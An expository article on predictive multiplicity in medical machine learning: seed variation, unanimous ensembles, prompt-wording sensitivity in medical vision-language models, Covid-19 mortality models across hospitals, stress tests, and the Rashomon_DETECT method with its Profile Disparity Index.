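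The evidence covers only three sizes of one architecture, all pretrained on ImageNet. It suggests that a developer who has already chosen a neural network need not avoid a larger one for fear of more conflicts. It gives no reason to expect a neural network to be more consistent than logistic regression, and in Miller and Blume's simulation the neural network was less consistent.

### Ensembles that answer only when unanimous

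Lockfisch and colleagues then combined networks into ensembles. An ensemble gives a diagnosis only if all its networks agree. Otherwise it abstains and a clinician reads the image. Coverage is the share of images on which the ensemble gives a diagnosis. To test consistency, they repeatedly drew two ensembles of the same size, with no networks in common, and compared their diagnoses.

| | Blood cells, ConvNeXt | Breast ultrasound, ResNet50 |
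|---|---|---|
| Coverage with two networks | 99.4% | 87.9% |
| Agreement between ensembles of two | 99.95% | 98.4% |
| Coverage with five networks | 99.0% | 71.3% |
| Agreement between ensembles of five | 100% | 100% |

The agreement figures include only images on which both ensembles gave a diagnosis. Five networks were enough to eliminate contradictions in both cases, but a clinician would have to read far more of the breast ultrasounds (more than one in four) than of the blood cell images (one in a hundred).

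For ensembles of ten, the paper also reports a stricter measure of stability. This is the percentage of images diagnosed by one ensemble that receive the same diagnosis from a second, so an abstention by the second counts against stability. Ensembles of ten were still more stable than single networks in 18 of the 20 pairings of images and architecture. For OCT scans with ConvNeXt, for example, stability was 95.9% for single networks and 97.4% for ensembles.

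Both exceptions were for breast ultrasound, where stability fell from 90.0% to 87.9% with ResNet50 and from 89.4% to 87.0% with EfficientNetB2. The second ensemble's frequent abstentions probably explain the drop, since with ResNet50 even ensembles of five had stopped contradicting each other. For a patient, chance still determines whether the software gives a diagnosis or passes the image to a clinician.

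Unanimity generally improved accuracy too. When all six ResNet50 networks in an ensemble agreed on a breast ultrasound, they were right 92.4% of the time, about as often as the best of the 50 networks. But the ensemble classified only 75.3% of the images, presumably the easier ones. On 156 images, it would make about nine errors and leave 39 images to a clinician, while the best single network would classify all 156 and make about 12 errors. The ensemble's main advantage is that a developer can build it without knowing which network is best.

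The networks in an ensemble can all agree and still be wrong. On some chest X-rays, every network gave the same wrong diagnosis, so the ensemble gave that diagnosis with high confidence. Adding networks barely helps with such images, because all the networks learn from the same images and labels. Models that predict Covid-19 deaths from hospital records can share errors in the same way.

Lockfisch and colleagues suggest that diagnoses with high agreement may be suitable for automation. A hospital would first need to measure, in its own patients, how accurate the unanimous diagnoses are and how many serious cases the ensemble unanimously misses. The researchers describe their rule as deliberately simple, and models can be combined in less strict ways.

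### Large pretrained medical models

ImageNet contains few medical images, so a model pretrained on many X-rays or scans might depend less on the seed than one pretrained on ImageNet. *Cracks in Embeddings*, a 2026 study of four pretrained models for chest X-rays, fine-tuned each one with three new seeds. The standard deviation of the AUC was 0.001 or less for two models, 0.006 for a third, and 0.014 for the fourth, CheXWorld. CheXWorld's AUC was 0.616 with the original seed and averaged 0.579 with the new ones.

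*Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) reports similar variation for a model that answers questions about liver CT scans. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of its accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 1.59 percentage points, depending on the training method.

These averages can't show whether individual diagnoses were stable. CheXNet's scores for individual X-rays varied from one training run to the next, even though its AUC was about as steady as these averages. To find out whether newer models have the same problem, researchers would need to publish the variation for each image.

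The choice of random seed can also change a study's conclusions. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested models pretrained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Fine-tuning the whole model improved average performance in 23 of 30 comparisons, but only five of the gains exceeded twice the standard deviation across seeds. In one comparison, it lowered performance by 0.060 with a single seed but raised it by 0.059 on average over five seeds.

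Agreement between different pretrained models is not a reliable sign of quality either. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared how 18 public models represent chest X-rays internally. A model's agreement with the others did not correlate significantly with its accuracy. Three models developed for medical images were among the four most accurate and also among the four that agreed least with the rest.

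Models that accept questions in ordinary language add another arbitrary choice, the wording of the question. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested nine such models on chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. A language model reworded 26,850 questions, and a second language model removed the rewordings that changed the meaning, leaving 92,856. The share of yes-or-no answers that changed with the wording ranged from 3% to 37%. Replacing a term with a synonym caused fewer changes than asking whether there was "any sign of" a finding.

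The conflicting answers here come from one model, so this is not strictly predictive multiplicity. But a hospital that builds the model into its software has to choose one wording, and may have no medical reason to prefer it to another. *PathLang* (2026) makes a similar point about tissue images, where pathologists routinely use different terms for the same diagnosis.

A model can give consistent answers because it makes little use of the image. Rewording a question about whether a finding was present changed the larger MedGemma model's answer 9.4% of the time and the smaller model's 18.2%. When Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-rays with blank images, the larger model gave the same answer as before in 85% of cases, compared with 66% for the smaller one. Some of these unchanged answers are harmless, since a model that correctly answers "no" for a healthy patient should probably also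 answer "no" for a blank image. But the larger model also changed its answer less often when given another patient's X-ray, in 20% of cases compared with 31% for the smaller one.

The two models do not show a general trade-off between consistency and attention to the image. Across all types of question on the American X-rays, the smaller model was more consistent, changing 6.7% of its answers compared with 10.6% for the larger model.

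Developers can train a model to be more consistent. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method that adjusts only a few layers of the smaller MedGemma model and rewards both consistency and accuracy. With this method, the model changed its answer 69.6% less often. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's tests, adjusting all the layers made the model even more consistent on the American X-rays but lowered its accuracy on the Spanish ones from 59% to 40%. Adjusting only a few layers raised that accuracy to 82%.

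## Covid-19 deaths in five Brazilian hospitals: whether equal models stay equal elsewhere

Lockfisch and colleagues tested their networks on images from the same collections as the training images. A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere needs to know whether models that tied on the developer's data will also tie on its own patients.

In *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026) compared five algorithms on adults treated for covid-19 at five Brazilian hospitals between March and August 2020. Their tables cover 4,377 patients, of whom 1,245 (28%) died in hospital. The abstract gives the total as 4,337, apparently by mistake.

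All the models used the same 22 predictors from around the time of admission, including age, sex, heart rate, blood pressure, blood counts and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Four of the five algorithms combine many decision trees: random forest, XGBoost, and the similar LightGBM and CatBoost. The fifth, TabPFN, is a neural network already trained to work with tables of data. The researchers trained the models on 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%.

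On the pooled test patients, every model had an AUC of 0.85 or 0.86, so a tolerance of 0.01 would admit all five to the Rashomon set. Their predictions for individual patients agreed less closely. The researchers measured agreement between each pair of models with R², the share of the variation in one model's predictions explained by a linear fit to the other's. R² ranged from 0.56 for the random forest and LightGBM to 0.80 for XGBoost and CatBoost. Differences in scale may explain part of the disagreement. LightGBM gave many patients risks close to 0 or 1, while the forest gave more intermediate ones, and this alone lowers R² even if two models rank patients in the same order.

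### What agreement was worth

The researchers also turned each prediction into a yes-or-no forecast of death. All five models' forecasts were correct for 66.5% of test patients, and all five were wrong for 11.5%. The forecasts differed for the remaining 22%, or roughly 290 people.

The models agreed on 78% of patients, but about one in seven of those unanimous forecasts was wrong, so a doctor can't tell from agreement alone whether the models are right. The models mostly failed on the same people, as the imaging networks did on some chest X-rays. Independent errors would rarely have coincided this often, because no model can have been wrong about more than 33.5% of patients, and five independent models with that error rate would all be wrong about only 0.4%.

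Some of these shared errors are due to chance. If 100 patients each have a 15% risk of death, five perfectly calibrated models will predict survival for all of them, and about 15 will die. Other errors may come from missing information. The 22 predictors do not include oxygen saturation or other illnesses such as heart or kidney disease. A widely tested British score for covid-19 uses both. A sixth algorithm would not help with either problem, but a new predictor might reduce the errors caused by missing information.

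The patients whom all five models misclassified differed from the correctly classified patients in age, respiratory rate, lymphocyte count and several other measurements. These differences are expected because the models relied heavily on many of these variables. A model that relies on age, for example, will tend to misclassify old people who survive and young people who die. The p-values deserve little weight because the researchers used a paired test for some comparisons, even though the two groups contain different people.

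For the 22% of patients on whom the models disagreed, the forecast depended on the choice of algorithm. Some of these disagreements may be trivial, such as predicted risks of 49% and 51%. Their number also depends on the cut-off, which was presumably the software's default of 50%. Before training, the researchers duplicated the records of patients who died until these records made up half the training set. This multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 2.5, so a patient with a true risk of 20% would get a prediction of about 39%. A cut-off of 50% therefore corresponds to a true risk of about 28%. A hospital that wanted to monitor everyone with a true risk above 10% would need a lower cut-off, and the models would disagree on different patients.

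### How much the hospital itself predicts

Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho also trained each algorithm separately at each hospital.

| Hospital | Patients | Died | Random forest | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 456 | 10% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1,359 | 7% | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1,776 | 42% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
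| 4 | 247 | 15% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 539 | 61% | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| All | 4,377 | 28% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Hospitals 3 and 5 had 86% of the deaths, but no algorithm exceeded an AUC of 0.73 at either. The pooled AUC is much higher because it compares pairs of patients, one who died and one who survived, and in three-quarters of these pairs the two were in different hospitals. Predicting each hospital's death rate for all of its patients would give a pooled AUC of 0.76.

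The hospital's name was not a predictor, but the models could pick up some of the same information from differences in the patients or in how staff recorded measurements. For example, Hospital 2's patients were on average ten years younger than Hospital 3's. The tie at 0.85–0.86 may therefore partly reflect the models' ability to tell hospitals apart, which does not help a doctor working in one of them.

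*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a more extreme case. A neural network detected hip fractures on X-rays with a C statistic of 0.78. The C statistic fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, pain and other characteristics. It fell to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they also matched for hospital factors such as the scanner model and the priority of the order.

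### A different ranking at each site

At Hospital 2, CatBoost had the highest AUC (0.90) and TabPFN the lowest (0.82). At Hospital 3, TabPFN had the highest (0.72). The researchers call TabPFN the most stable algorithm because its AUC varied least between hospitals, but the variation was small partly because TabPFN did badly at Hospital 2, where most of the others did well.

In *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026) define three kinds of Rashomon set for models evaluated at several sites, where institutions train a model together without sharing their data. A global Rashomon set applies the tolerance to performance averaged over all sites. A *t*-agreement set requires a model to meet the tolerance at a chosen share *t* of the sites, and individual sets apply it at each site separately.

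The same idea applies to the Brazilian algorithms. If an algorithm qualifies by coming within 0.02 of the best AUC, all five qualify on the pooled data, but none qualifies at every hospital. TabPFN qualifies at four of the five hospitals, LightGBM at two, and the other three algorithms at three each.

Much of this variation could be noise. If the researchers held back 30% of patients at each site for testing, Hospital 4's test set had about 74 patients and 11 deaths. An AUC of 0.86 would then have a 95% margin of error of about 0.14, far larger than the differences between the algorithms. At Hospital 2, with about 28 deaths in the test set, the margin would be about 0.09. Even the gap between CatBoost and TabPFN there is not conclusive, although testing both on the same patients makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

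The paper overstates death rates in its patient subgroups. The researchers sorted patients with similar measurements into five clusters and reported death rates from 22% to 80%. The clusters contain 4,384 records, more than the whole study, and exactly half are deaths, so they must come from the training set, which contains duplicated records. Correcting for the duplication gives death rates of about 10% to 61%.

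The researchers then retrained and tested the algorithms within each cluster by cross-validation. Copies of the same patient's record could end up in both the training and the test data, so a model could score higher by memorising them. In one cluster, TabPFN had an AUC of 0.75 while the others reached about 0.85. TabPFN may have been worse at predicting deaths, or it may only have memorised less.

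### Testing at a hospital that supplied no data

The researchers retrained the algorithms at each hospital, so the table does not show how a model trained at one hospital performs at another. Wichmann, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the performance of machine learning algorithms for health outcomes predictions*, came closer to testing this, with data on 8,477 patients at 18 hospitals in the same Brazilian network. They trained XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost in eight ways, three of which used no data from the hospital where they tested the model.

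With local training, the three algorithms had the best AUC about equally often: XGBoost at seven hospitals, CatBoost at six and LightGBM at five. When the training data came from all the other hospitals instead, LightGBM was best at 12, XGBoost at five and CatBoost at one. A developer who had chosen CatBoost for its local results would usually have had a better option for use at another hospital. However, the 18 comparisons using other hospitals' data are not independent, because leaving out one hospital at a time changes the training data only slightly, so each algorithm produced 18 very similar models.

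Local training beat all seven alternatives at 11 of the 18 hospitals. Savalli, Wichmann and colleagues (2024) found the same for intensive care admission at 11 of 14 hospitals and for mechanical ventilation at 10, in *Multicenter comparative analysis of local and aggregated data training strategies*. Three hospitals with fewer than 100 patients always did better with data from elsewhere. But local training also did best for both outcomes at a hospital with 56 patients. The test set there would have had about 17 people, so better results at a small site are weak evidence for local training.

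### Eight finished models in 18 countries

de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, carried out a true external validation of a set of models. They applied eight published models and scores to about 47,000 hospital patients in 27 groups from 18 countries. The table shows the four that ranked patients best.

| Model | C statistic, development | C statistic, new patients | Observed / predicted deaths | Calibration slope |
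|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| Wang clinical model | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Xie model | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Hu model | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.32 |

The models' ranking in new patients is the exact reverse of their ranking in development. The developers each used different patients, so the first column is not a fair comparison, but hospitals make this kind of comparison when they read the original papers. The 4C score was developed with data from 260 British hospitals and held up. The Hu model was developed with data from patients with severe covid-19 at a single Chinese hospital.

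A calibration slope below 1 means predicted risks are too extreme, which de Jong and colleagues suggest could be due to overfitting. With a slope of 0.45 and no other error, patients given a 90% risk would have a real risk of about 73%, and those given a 10% risk would have one of about 27%. The Xie model could therefore predict nearly the right number of deaths overall and still misestimate most patients' risks.

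Not every hospital had recorded every predictor, so the researchers tested the Wang model in 24 groups of patients but the 4C score in only six. The 4C score was still the best at ranking patients by risk in an additional analysis that adjusted for country. None of the models was well calibrated in every country. At a new site, the number of deaths could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to more than twice what the 4C score predicts.

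De Jong and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating even the best models before use, by adjusting two numbers:

log-odds of new risk = *a* + *b* × log-odds of old risk

A hospital estimates *a* and *b* from its own patients. As long as *b* is positive, recalibration doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so it can fix calibration but not a poor C statistic. A hospital with enough local data should recalibrate each candidate before comparing them. Otherwise it may reject the model that ranks patients best because of poor calibration it could have corrected.

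### Stress tests

The covid-19 models diverged, which is not surprising because they had different developers, predictors and patients. D'Amour et al. (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that nearly identical models can diverge too. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Such models show the Rashomon effect, and they may behave differently in use. The work first appeared as a preprint in 2020 and includes three medical experiments.

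In the first experiment, the researchers trained neural networks to grade diabetic retinopathy, or retinal damage from diabetes, changing only the random seed between networks. The networks performed almost equally well on ordinary test images, but their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. In the second experiment, the networks identified skin conditions, and differences between them emerged when the researchers compared accuracy by skin type.

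The third used hospital records to predict acute kidney injury. These records also reflect hospital routine, such as the time of day when staff order blood tests. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and changed the mix of tests, networks that had performed similarly in standard evaluation differed in how much their predictions changed.

Stress tests like these measure performance under a specific change that could occur in practice. They can distinguish between models that ordinary validation can't, such as the two single-sign models, A and B. Suppose a second hospital has the same kinds of patients, but its staff record sign B in only half of the people who have it. Model A's AUC stays at 0.68, but model B's falls from 0.68 to 0.59, and model B predicts 38 events when 52 occur. The developer could have discovered this without new patients by deleting half the entries for sign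 B from the original data.

The result depends on which change the developer tests. If the second hospital under-recorded sign A instead, model B would do better. A stress test therefore helps choose a model only if someone knows how the new hospital differs.

### Do equal models drift apart?

Recent imaging studies have run variations of the first of these experiments. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* reports results for four seeds, using a kappa score that is 1 when the model's grades match the reference grades exactly. The score averaged 0.882 on the collection that supplied the training images and 0.410 on another collection, where the standard deviation was about six times as large (0.057 versus 0.009). Depending on the seed, the model detected between 16% and 35% of the patients in the second collection who needed referral.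 The seed used for the study's main results happened to be the best of the four on that collection.

*Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation* describes a model trained with five seeds to outline polyps in the bowel. Its accuracy varied two to four times as much between seeds on images from other data sets. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* compares two systems for outlining brain tumours on African scans. Changing the seed made as much difference as changing the system for the tumour core, but the seed mattered far less for the whole tumour.

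*ECG-LabWAS* (2026) is a counterexample. Its model detects abnormal blood test results from a heart tracing. Across three seeds, its AUC was 0.611–0.618 on patients from the original source and 0.623–0.627 on patients from another. These figures summarize many blood tests, so larger differences on individual tests could have cancelled out.

Theory also gives a reason to expect some stability. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that near-optimal models remain near-optimal, with a slightly larger tolerance, after a small change in the mix of patients. In a simple version of the argument, moving to a new hospital changes every model's loss by at most η. A model that was within ε of the best can get worse by at most η, and a competitor can improve by at most η, so the model is still within ε + 2η of the best.

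If the tolerance is 0.005 in Brier score and the change is at most 0.002, the new tolerance is 0.009, and the models are still close. If the change can be as large as 0.05, the bound is 0.105, which is too loose to be of much use. The retinal models lost more than half their kappa score when they moved, so a guarantee for small changes is of little help for them. The theorem also doesn't limit how much two models can disagree about one patient.

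### Simulating a new scanner

Developers often test image models by changing the images' brightness or contrast. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) instead trained a generative model to redraw each X-ray as if it came from another scanner or from a patient of the other sex. They compared the predicted change in performance with the actual change on real images.

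For pneumonia on chest X-rays from two makes of scanner, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.93 across 18 networks, compared with 0.30 for the best of the simpler tests. In mammography the correlation was 0.69, and the method underestimated some of the losses.

A developer choosing among equal models needs to know which of them will do best on the new scanner. The study's rank correlation for the scanner test was 0.49, meaning the method put 114 of the 153 possible pairs of networks in the right order. But nine networks moved to one make of scanner, where performance generally fell, and nine moved to the other, where it generally rose. If every network followed this pattern, the 81 pairs that mix the two directions would all have been easy to order. That would leave only 33 correct out of the 72 pairs in which both networks faced the same change, no better than guessing.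 The method may therefore be good for predicting that performance will fall on a new scanner, but much less useful for picking the network that will perform best there.

Stress tests can also check whether a model's behaviour makes medical sense. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 US patients after treatment for prostate cancer. They varied the cancer stage while keeping everything else fixed. Both XGBoost and a neural network predicted better survival at some more advanced stages than at less advanced ones, and the two models' curves looked quite different.

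The researchers asked clinicians which predictors should affect survival in only one direction, then built these rules into XGBoost. The constrained model performed as well as the original. A developer can therefore sometimes exclude implausible members of the Rashomon set without reducing measured performance. A test on the same registry can't show whether the constrained model would do better at another hospital.

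### Why one comparison is not enough

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no one can validate a prediction model once and for all. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how their staff and equipment measure things, and both change over time. A successful external validation therefore shows only that a model worked in one place and period. The researchers recommend testing models at many sites, checking them locally before use, and monitoring them afterwards.

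The argument is stronger for a choice among several models, because their ranking can change even when every model still works. A hospital should test all the candidates on the same patients. In one study of 104 cardiovascular models, the median C statistic fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in new data, and about a third of the drop occurred because the new patients were more alike and so harder to rank. A hospital that tested one model on a varied group and another on a uniform one could easily mistake this effect for a difference between the models.

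Distinguishing between models that perform similarly also takes more data than validating one model. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. With 100 deaths and 250 survivors, an AUC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.06. Even if the AUCs of two models tested on those patients have a correlation of 0.8, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 0.035, which is more than the 0.03 difference between the 4C score and the Wang model. When the difference is this small, the hospital could reasonably choose the model whose predictors it already records, and keep calculating the other model's predictions in the background so that it can repeat the comparison as deaths accumulate.

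The two models' predictions would also have to be compared with what happened to patients, because both models could become wrong in the same way without disagreeing. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study by Davis and colleagues, who used several algorithms, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, to predict kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals. They built the models on admissions from 2003 and followed their performance to 2012. The C statistics stayed at around 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk as kidney injury became less common.

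## Survival in a rare immune disorder: selecting the most different models

When many models perform equally well, doctors cannot examine them all. *Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data* (Kobylińska, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2023; journal version November 2024) proposes a method for selecting the few that differ most in how they use a patient's data. The method came from a study of haemophagocytic lymphohistiocytosis (HLH), a rare syndrome of extreme inflammation.

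Untreated HLH is almost always fatal, and many patients die even with the best treatment. Cancers, infections and autoimmune diseases can trigger it, and it affects different organs in different patients, so the outcome is hard to predict. Patients who live for six months have a much better outlook. The researchers therefore predicted six-month survival in 101 adults from 19 variables, including age, blood counts, liver enzymes and clotting tests.

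They trained support vector machines, single decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting models (which include XGBoost). A random forest had the highest AUC on the test patients, 0.81, and became the reference model. Five other random forests and four gradient boosting models had AUCs above 0.77, which implies a tolerance of 0.04. No support vector machine or single tree exceeded 0.77.

### Comparing the direction of two curves

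Kobylińska and colleagues compare models by their partial dependence profiles. To find a model's average prediction at a platelet count of 50, a developer sets every patient's count to 50, leaves the other variables as they are, and averages the predictions. Repeating this for other counts gives a curve, which is the model's profile for platelet count.

Models that perform identically can have very different curves. *Performance is not enough* (2023) presents a linear model, a decision tree, a neural network and a random forest that each explain 72.9% of the variation in the same test data, yet their curves clearly differ for each of the three predictors.

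The Profile Disparity Index (PDI) is the share of a variable's range over which two models' curves move in different directions:

PDI = length of the range where the directions differ / length of the whole range

The index is 0 if two curves always move in the same direction (up, down or flat) and 1 if they never do. In this invented example, three models predict survival from a laboratory value between 0 and 100.

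| Laboratory value | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 50% | 56% | 60% | 63% | 65% |
| Model 2 | 40% | 50% | 58% | 62% | 54% | 45% |
| Model 3 | 40% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |

Models 1 and 2 both rise over the first three of the five intervals, then move in opposite directions, so their PDI is 2/5, or 0.4. Models 1 and 3 both rise over the first interval, but model 3 is flat after that, so their PDI is 4/5, or 0.8.

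Ordinary distance between the curves gives the opposite ranking. Across the six values, the root mean square difference from model 1 is 9.0 percentage points for model 2 and 4.9 for model 3.

Kobylińska and colleagues compared the PDI with two distance measures, one based on the curves' heights and one on their slopes. They simulated eight kinds of relationship between curves, with 100 pairs of each. The PDI was 0 for smooth curves that both rose, even at different rates, and usually 1 for curves that moved in opposite directions. It gave high values when one curve rose in steps and the other in a straight line, even though both had the same overall trend. The researchers concluded that no measure was best in every situation.

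### How Rashomon_DETECT chooses

The selection algorithm, Rashomon_DETECT, works as follows:

1. Start with the reference model.
2. Keep every model whose performance is within the tolerance.
3. Calculate each model's curve for every variable.
4. For each pair of models, calculate the PDI for every variable and average the results.
5. Add the model with the largest average difference from the models already chosen.
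6. Repeat the fifth step until there are *k* models.

The developer chooses *k*. For HLH, the researchers took the square root of the nine models other than the reference, which gave three.

The fifth step can select a model that is nearly identical to one already chosen, because its average difference from all the chosen models can still be large. Suppose the algorithm has chosen two models, R and X, and has to pick a third.

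| Candidate | Difference from R | Difference from X | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Z | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

The algorithm picks Z, which adds little because it is almost a copy of R. A rule based on the difference from the nearest chosen model would pick Y.

### Three models of survival

In the HLH study, the algorithm added two gradient boosting models to the reference forest. Every boosting model differed more from the reference than any other forest did. The largest differences, with PDIs above 0.5, were for platelet count and activated partial thromboplastin time (APTT), a test of how long blood takes to clot.

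All three models reflected the danger of very low platelet counts. Below about 20 billion per litre, patients risk fatal bleeding. Above that level, the forest's curve soon flattened, while the boosting models continued to distinguish between higher counts. Kobylińska and colleagues suggest that these smaller differences reflect overall disease activity and may not directly affect survival.

The researchers preferred the boosting models' curves for APTT, although the forest had the highest AUC. For patients with a normal clotting time, the boosting models predicted an average survival of 70–80%. Above 40 seconds, their predictions fell quickly to less than 60%, which could reflect a higher risk of life-threatening bleeding.

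Kobylińska and colleagues conclude that developers can place more trust in the analysis if even the most different models have similar curves. If the curves differ, they argue, developers could choose a model that fits medical knowledge better, handles unusual patients better or is more stable, even if it doesn't have the highest AUC. They also suggest giving clinicians several models.

### Four other medical data sets

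The researchers repeated the procedure on data about Covid-19, diabetes, liver disease and heart disease, using only random forests and gradient boosting. They selected each Rashomon set by average AUC in five-fold cross-validation, which is usually steadier than the AUC on a single small test set. The table shows the PDI for each pair of the three models selected using that index.

| Data set | Most different pair | Middle pair | Most similar pair |
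|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Diabetes (Pima) | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Liver disease (ILPD) | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Heart disease | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

For diabetes, two of the three selected models were much closer to each other than to the third. The averaging rule may have selected a near-duplicate, or the set may have contained only two distinct kinds of curve. The selected models differed most visibly in how they used age and insulin.

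Kobylińska and colleagues judged the results by plotting every model's curves and checking whether the selected ones looked different, which they mostly did. This shows that the algorithm finds unusual curves, but not that doctors who see them choose better models.

The researchers also matched the measure to the data, using the PDI for three data sets but ordinary distance for heart disease, where many curves were jagged. This is reasonable for exploration, but a developer who chooses a measure after seeing the curves can influence which models the algorithm selects.

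### Whether the ten models really tied

The preprint does not report how many of the 101 HLH patients were in the test set. If there were about 30, half of whom survived, the standard error of an AUC of 0.81 would be roughly 0.08, and a 95% interval would run from about 0.65 to 0.97. The tolerance of 0.04 would then be only about half a standard error.

With 15 survivors and 15 deaths, the AUC is based on 225 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died, and each patient appears in 15 of them. Moving one survivor from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 0.067, enough to remove the best model from the set.

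Comparing models on the same patients removes some of this noise. But if two models' AUCs had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.05, still larger than the tolerance. Some of the excluded support vector machines may therefore have been as good as the forest, and some of the ten qualifying models may have been clearly worse. The reference model's AUC is also probably too high, because that model was the best of many on the same test patients.

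The small sample also makes the curves unreliable. At most 50 of the 101 patients can belong to the smaller outcome group, which is fewer than three per variable, whereas the unstable GUSTO-I models built from 500 patients had about four deaths per predictor. A different sample of HLH patients might have given the same forest a different curve for APTT.

Developers can check this by refitting the reference forest on bootstrap samples and calculating the PDI between each new forest and the original. If those values are as large as the PDIs between the original forest and the boosting models, the differences in the study could be due to which patients it happened to include.

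Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, studied how explanations change with sample size. For each of five data sets, they trained the three best-performing models on increasingly large samples and compared the models' SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the variables that contributed to it. Explanations based on fewer than 128 cases varied widely. In the Framingham heart study, the Pima diabetes data and a data set on reoffending, the models' explanations agreed more as samples grew.

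The other two data sets were exceptions. One had only 100 students, but the explanations agreed even in small samples because the outcome was very easy to predict. In data on German borrowers, agreement was sometimes high in small samples even though the models predicted poorly. A sample of 101 can therefore be large enough, but agreement in a small sample does not prove that the models have learned anything useful.

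### What counts as a difference

The high PDI for platelet count may exaggerate how much the models disagree. The forest's curve was flat over much of the range while the boosting curves kept changing, and the index counts those stretches as differences in direction. Model 3 in the invented example has the same shape. Doctors would probably consider a flat curve and a gently rising one much closer than a rising curve and a falling one.

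The index also does not measure the size of an effect. Two models have a PDI of 1 if one's predicted survival rises from 50% to 51% while the other's falls from 51% to 50%, but a PDI of 0 if one's rises from 50% to 51% and the other's from 10% to 90%.

This matters more after averaging over variables, because unimportant variables count as much as important ones. Suppose two models with 19 variables have curves that run in opposite directions for two important variables and in the same direction for the rest. Their average PDI is 2/19, or 0.11. Two other models have matching curves for every important variable, but their curves for ten unimportant variables fluctuate around a flat line and differ in direction half the time. Their average is 5/19, or 0.26, so the algorithm rates them as more different. Kobylińska and colleagues suggest weighting the average in future work. Weights based on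 each variable's importance would help.

Another problem is that evaluating the curves at evenly spaced values can give too much weight to values that few patients have. If the highest platelet count is 600 but nearly all patients are below 200, about two-thirds of the evenly spaced values describe very few people. Using patients' actual values, which the method also allows, gives more weight to the values that doctors usually see.

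When a model leaves out a variable, the algorithm substitutes a flat line for the missing curve. A model that omits a useless variable can therefore appear entirely different from one that gives it a tiny effect. Categorical variables have no slope, so the researchers use another distance measure for them, and its values may not be on the same scale as the PDI.

Correlated variables can create differences that affect no real patient. Suppose two laboratory values are always equal, and two models predict risk in percent as follows:

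- Model P: 10 + 2 × first value + 2 × second value
- Model Q: 10 + 6 × first value − 2 × second value

Both models predict a 30% risk for a patient with a value of 5 on both tests, and they agree for every other patient too. But the partial dependence curve for the second value rises in model P and falls in model Q, so its PDI is 1. Partial dependence changes one value while holding the other fixed, which creates patients who do not exist. Accumulated local effects, an alternative the preprint mentions, avoids the most unrealistic combinations but would give the same opposite slopes here.

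Platelet count and APTT measure different parts of blood clotting, but both can become abnormal in severe disease. If they were correlated in these patients, the forest might have used other variables to get the same information that the boosting models got from APTT. A developer could refit each model without APTT and check whether its performance or predictions changed.

The index can also miss differences that affect patients. Suppose that in one model, a marker raises the predicted risk in women and lowers it by the same amount in men. With equal numbers of women and men, the marker's average curve is flat. A model that ignores the marker also has a flat curve, so the PDI for the marker is 0, although the two models give many patients different risks. The preprint does not report how much the three HLH models' predictions for individual patients differed, which a doctor would need to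 know before choosing between them.

### Measuring predictions and importance instead

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) lists many other ways to measure differences within a Rashomon set. Some compare the models' predictions. These include ambiguity, discrepancy, the range from a person's lowest to highest predicted risk, and Rashomon capacity. Rashomon capacity is 1 when all models give a person the same risk, and for yes-or-no outcomes it reaches 2 when one model predicts 0% and another 100%. Its scale is hard to interpret. A patient whose risk is 12% with one model and 40% with another has a capacity of only about 1.05, although the choice of model could easily change the treatment.

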